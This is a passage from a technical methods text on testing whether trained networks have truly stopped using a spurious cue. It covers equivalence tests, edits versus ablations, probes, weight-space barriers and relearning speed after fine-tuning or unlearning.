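For each input *i*, run the network once with a cue for label A and once with a cue for label B. Let *d*_i be the resulting difference in A's lead over B, which is positive if the cue draws the output towards its own label. If *n* inputs have a mean shift *d̄* and a standard deviation *s*, and the limit is δ, the test uses two statistics:

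*t*₁ = (*d̄* + δ)/(*s*/√*n*)

*t*₂ = (δ − *d̄*)/(*s*/√*n*)

If both are larger than about 1.65, the mean shift is within the limit at the 5% significance level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the mean lies entirely between −δ and δ.

Suppose the limit is 0.2, the mean shift is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.9. With 400 inputs, the standard error is 0.045, so *t*₁ is 5.8 and *t*₂ is 3.1, and the shift passes the test. The next table shows how the conclusion depends on the number of inputs.

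| Inputs | Ordinary test for any shift | 90% interval for the mean shift | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | *p* = 0.68 | −0.18 to 0.30 | Inconclusive |
| 400 | *p* = 0.18 | −0.01 to 0.13 | Within the limit |
| 10,000 | *p* < 0.001 | 0.05 to 0.07 | Real, but within the limit |

An author who tested only 40 inputs could truthfully report "no significant effect" even though the data are compatible with a shift of 0.3. With 10,000 inputs, the effect is highly significant but too small to matter by the standard chosen in advance.

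Opposite shifts can still cancel out in the mean, so the author should also compare the spread of the shifts with that of the baseline networks on the same inputs. If the baselines' spread is also about 0.9, side effects of the edit can explain the tested network's spread. If it is 0.2, the tested network is responding to something that has little effect on the baselines. An equivalence test on the difference in average absolute shift between the tested network and the baselines covers cases where opposite shifts cancel out.

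A claim about a training method also requires several training runs, however many inputs are tested. In all five of Zhang and colleagues' runs, correction data with the patch reduced reliance more than the same pictures without it, which gave *p* = 0.031 (1 in 2⁵). This is the lowest value their one-sided test can give with five runs, so more test pictures would not have lowered it.

### Common patterns of results

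| Result | What it supports | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect conflict accuracy, but edits shift the margin | The core feature outweighs the cue on these inputs, but the cue still has influence | Reject full replacement if the shift exceeds the limit and the baselines don't share it |
| Edits don't shift the margin, but a probe can read the cue | The network stores the cue without using it on these inputs | Accept the claim about behaviour if the controls worked |
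| An ablation changes the output, but edits don't | The component does other work, its contribution cancels out, or the edit missed part of the cue | Overwrite the component with its activation from the edited input |
| Edits change the output, but an ablation doesn't | Residual reliance through other components, or self-repair | Overwrite larger sets of components |
| No effect anywhere, and the positive control responds | Full replacement, within the limit and for the kinds of input tested | Report the limit and the inputs with the claim |
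| No effect anywhere, and the positive control fails or is missing | Nothing | Improve the test |

The results are hardest to interpret when ablating a component changes the margin but editing the cue out of the input does not. If replacing the component's activation with its activation from the edited input changes the margin, the component passes the cue on and something else cancels its contribution. The output then doesn't depend on the cue, but the network still has part of the mechanism for using it. If the replacement changes nothing, the ablation probably disturbed some other function of the component. That conclusion holds only if the edit removed the whole cue, because any part left in the edited input would also remain in the copied activation.

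In the reverse case, the edit result should normally take priority, because the ablation may have missed relevant components. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that earlier blocks of image classifiers usually did more to encode a cue, while later blocks were responsible for losing core features. Finding no effect from ablating a single late block is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores the cue.

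### Evidence about behaviour and about mechanism

A claim that the output no longer depends on the cue must be supported by input edits with working controls, across the full range of inputs the claim covers. It doesn't need ablations, because an input edit tests all the network's components at once.

Ablations alone can't show that the cue has been fully replaced, because researchers would have to find every component that carries it. Huang ranks evidence about a component from weakest to strongest as correlation, readability, an effect of intervening, a specific causal contribution, and a role in a mechanism. This ranking suits claims that a component does something, but it is harder to show that no component carries the cue, since strong evidence about five attention heads in GPT-2 small leaves the other 139 untested.

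Tests of the mechanism are important if people will use the network on inputs unlike those in the test, because contributions that cancelled on the test inputs may not cancel on the new ones. Barez and colleagues point out that an explanation of one trained network doesn't establish that the same mechanism works the same way at other stages of training or in other networks of the same kind.

### Whether fine-tuning removes the cue

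In an early test of a replacement claim, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022, *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 pictures to which they had added a small box whose location indicated the label. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on 2,500 pictures without boxes, a common way to make a network more robust.

The table gives results for networks whose original training data had boxes in 60% of the pictures. The last column shows how often the answer still matched the box after the researchers replaced the picture behind it. A network that ignored the box would score about 10%.

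| Further training | Accuracy, no box | Accuracy, matching box | Accuracy, randomly placed box | Answers matching the box, picture replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Whole network, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

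Testing the fine-tuned networks only on pictures without boxes would have shown respectable accuracy and no sign of a problem. The networks had learned to recognize objects, but usually followed the box if there was one. The fine-tuning pictures contained no boxes, so following the box never caused an error that training could correct. This may also be why retraining the last layer helped less here than it did for Qiu and colleagues, whose balanced data included examples where the cue agreed with the label and examples where it conflicted.

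The experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation, because data that contradicted the cue were more effective than data that left it out. Further training on pictures with the patch on the wrong objects reduced the share of changed predictions by 23.4 percentage points, while training on the same pictures without the patch reduced it by 8.7.

Lubana and colleagues also looked for a sign of a changed mechanism in the weights. Let θ₀ be the weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ the weights after it. The points on the straight line between them are

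θ(*t*) = (1 − *t*)θ₀ + *t*θ₁

with *t* running from 0 to 1. If the loss on the original data rises along this line, there is a barrier between the networks. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that a barrier means the networks use different mechanisms, provided that it remains after matching up corresponding neurons. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer. With small and medium learning rates, there was usually no barrier and the fine-tuned network still used the box. With a large learning rate, there was a barrier and the network ignored the box.

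With their connectivity-based method, they deliberately create such a barrier and make the average activations for each class similar with and without boxes. They describe the resulting networks as "completely invariant" to the cue. The CIFAR-10 accuracies in the table fit this description, but the CIFAR-100 results do not. On CIFAR-100, a matching box raised accuracy from 42.7% to 65.0%. When the researchers replaced the picture, 14.6% of answers still followed the box, compared with about 1% by chance among 100 classes.

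A barrier therefore can't replace an edit test, because it suggests that some mechanism has changed but not that the network has stopped using the cue. Lubana and colleagues also acknowledge that the absence of a barrier doesn't prove the mechanism is unchanged.

Luo and colleagues offer a possible reason why the learning rate matters so much. In their experiments with deleted grammar rules, the time to suppress the rules in the output was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the time to lose the internal representations was proportional to 1/η². Tripling the learning rate therefore made suppression three times faster and the loss of representations nine times faster. They attribute the slow loss to random variation between training batches, which gradually moves the weights, rather than to any pressure to forget. It is uncertain how far this applies to a cue such as a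 box in a photograph.

### Should the cue have to be unreadable?

The argument for requiring this is that a stored cue is easy to put back into use. A new last layer trained on biased data could rely on it immediately, and so could other systems built on the same activations. A stored cue might also affect the output on inputs that nobody tested. Good behaviour doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. Yong and colleagues prove that a network can exactly match a retrained network's outputs on all the data and still have different internal representations.

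An argument against requiring that probes find no trace of the cue is that even networks that never used it may fail. Probes can read simple properties of the input from an untrained network, and many tasks need information that is spurious for one label. For example, a network that describes photographs has to represent the grass behind a cow. Removing the cue can also damage the core feature if the two are correlated.

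For a claim about behaviour, the arguments against the requirement are stronger, because edits test the output directly. For a claim that training has removed the cue from the network, readability matters, but it should be enough that the cue is no more readable than in the baseline networks. A difference from the baselines isn't always a sign of the cue. One forgetting method in the study by Yong and colleagues produced a network whose activations hardly resembled those of the retrained networks (a similarity of 0.017). Its accuracy on the classes it was supposed to remember had fallen to 27.6%, so the method had damaged the network as a whole.

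### How quickly the cue returns

The quick return of a cue under further training doesn't by itself show that the network had kept it. Park and colleagues trained networks with a texture that didn't predict the label, and these networks began to rely on the texture within a single pass through data in which it did. Researchers therefore have to measure how much faster a network picks up the cue than one that learned the same task equally well but never had a reason to rely on the cue.

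Plantinga and colleagues added a second comparison to separate the effect of exposure to a lost language from the general benefit of having learned two languages. Their speech recognition networks had a 14% head start in relearning the lost language, and they needed 12.8% fewer steps than networks that had started with a different language. Most of the advantage therefore came from exposure to the lost language itself. For a spurious cue, the equivalent comparison would be with a network that had learned and then dropped a different cue.

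Studies of unlearning show what can go wrong without these comparisons. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a language model's score on the material it was supposed to forget fell from 78.9 to 0, then returned to 78.2 after further training. The material did not come back after interventions that left the weights unchanged, or after light changes such as storing the weights less precisely. A test that doesn't retrain the network can therefore miss how easily something returns. But the recovery alone doesn't show how much of it was relearning rather than new learning.

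Yong and colleagues made this comparison by training networks on five images from the forgotten class. They recorded how many passes through the data each network needed to recognize at least 90% of new images from that class.

| Network | Runs that recovered | Passes needed | Accuracy on the other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
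| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | Not reached | Not applicable |

The last four rows are forgetting methods. SSD and POUR-D left networks that recovered faster than the retrained ones and did better on the other classes, which is good evidence that those networks had retained something. SCRUB's even faster recovery is much less convincing, because a network that recognizes the forgotten class and gets everything else wrong may be giving the same answer to almost every image. A test with a spurious cue should likewise track accuracy on inputs without the cue.

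A slow return is also ambiguous. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks on the full grammar and counted the steps until the deleted rules were almost as common in the output as before. After fine-tuning had suppressed the rules but before it had erased their representations, the networks relearned all but the lowest-level rules faster than a new network learned them. But relearning took longer the more the networks had been fine-tuned, even while a probe could still read the representations almost perfectly. Further fine-tuning had made the deleted rules even less likely, and retraining first had to undo this. The networks always relearned the lowest-level rules more slowly than a new network learned them. These results come from a single training run.

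Suppression of this kind could also contribute to the mixed results in *UNO* (2025), which tested image generators after unlearning. With 20 examples and 50 training steps, every unlearned generator of handwritten digits recovered less of the forgotten material than a generator retrained without it. For CelebA portraits, every unlearned generator recovered more than the retrained one. Each test was run only once.

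Zero savings, or even slower relearning than in the baseline network, therefore don't prove that the cue is gone. To reduce the ambiguity, researchers can start the count once the tested network and the baseline respond equally to an edit of the cue, and report the whole course of relearning from that point. They should also run a probe before retraining. If the probe decodes the cue better than it does in the baseline networks, but the tested network relearns the cue slowly, the cue was more likely suppressed than removed.
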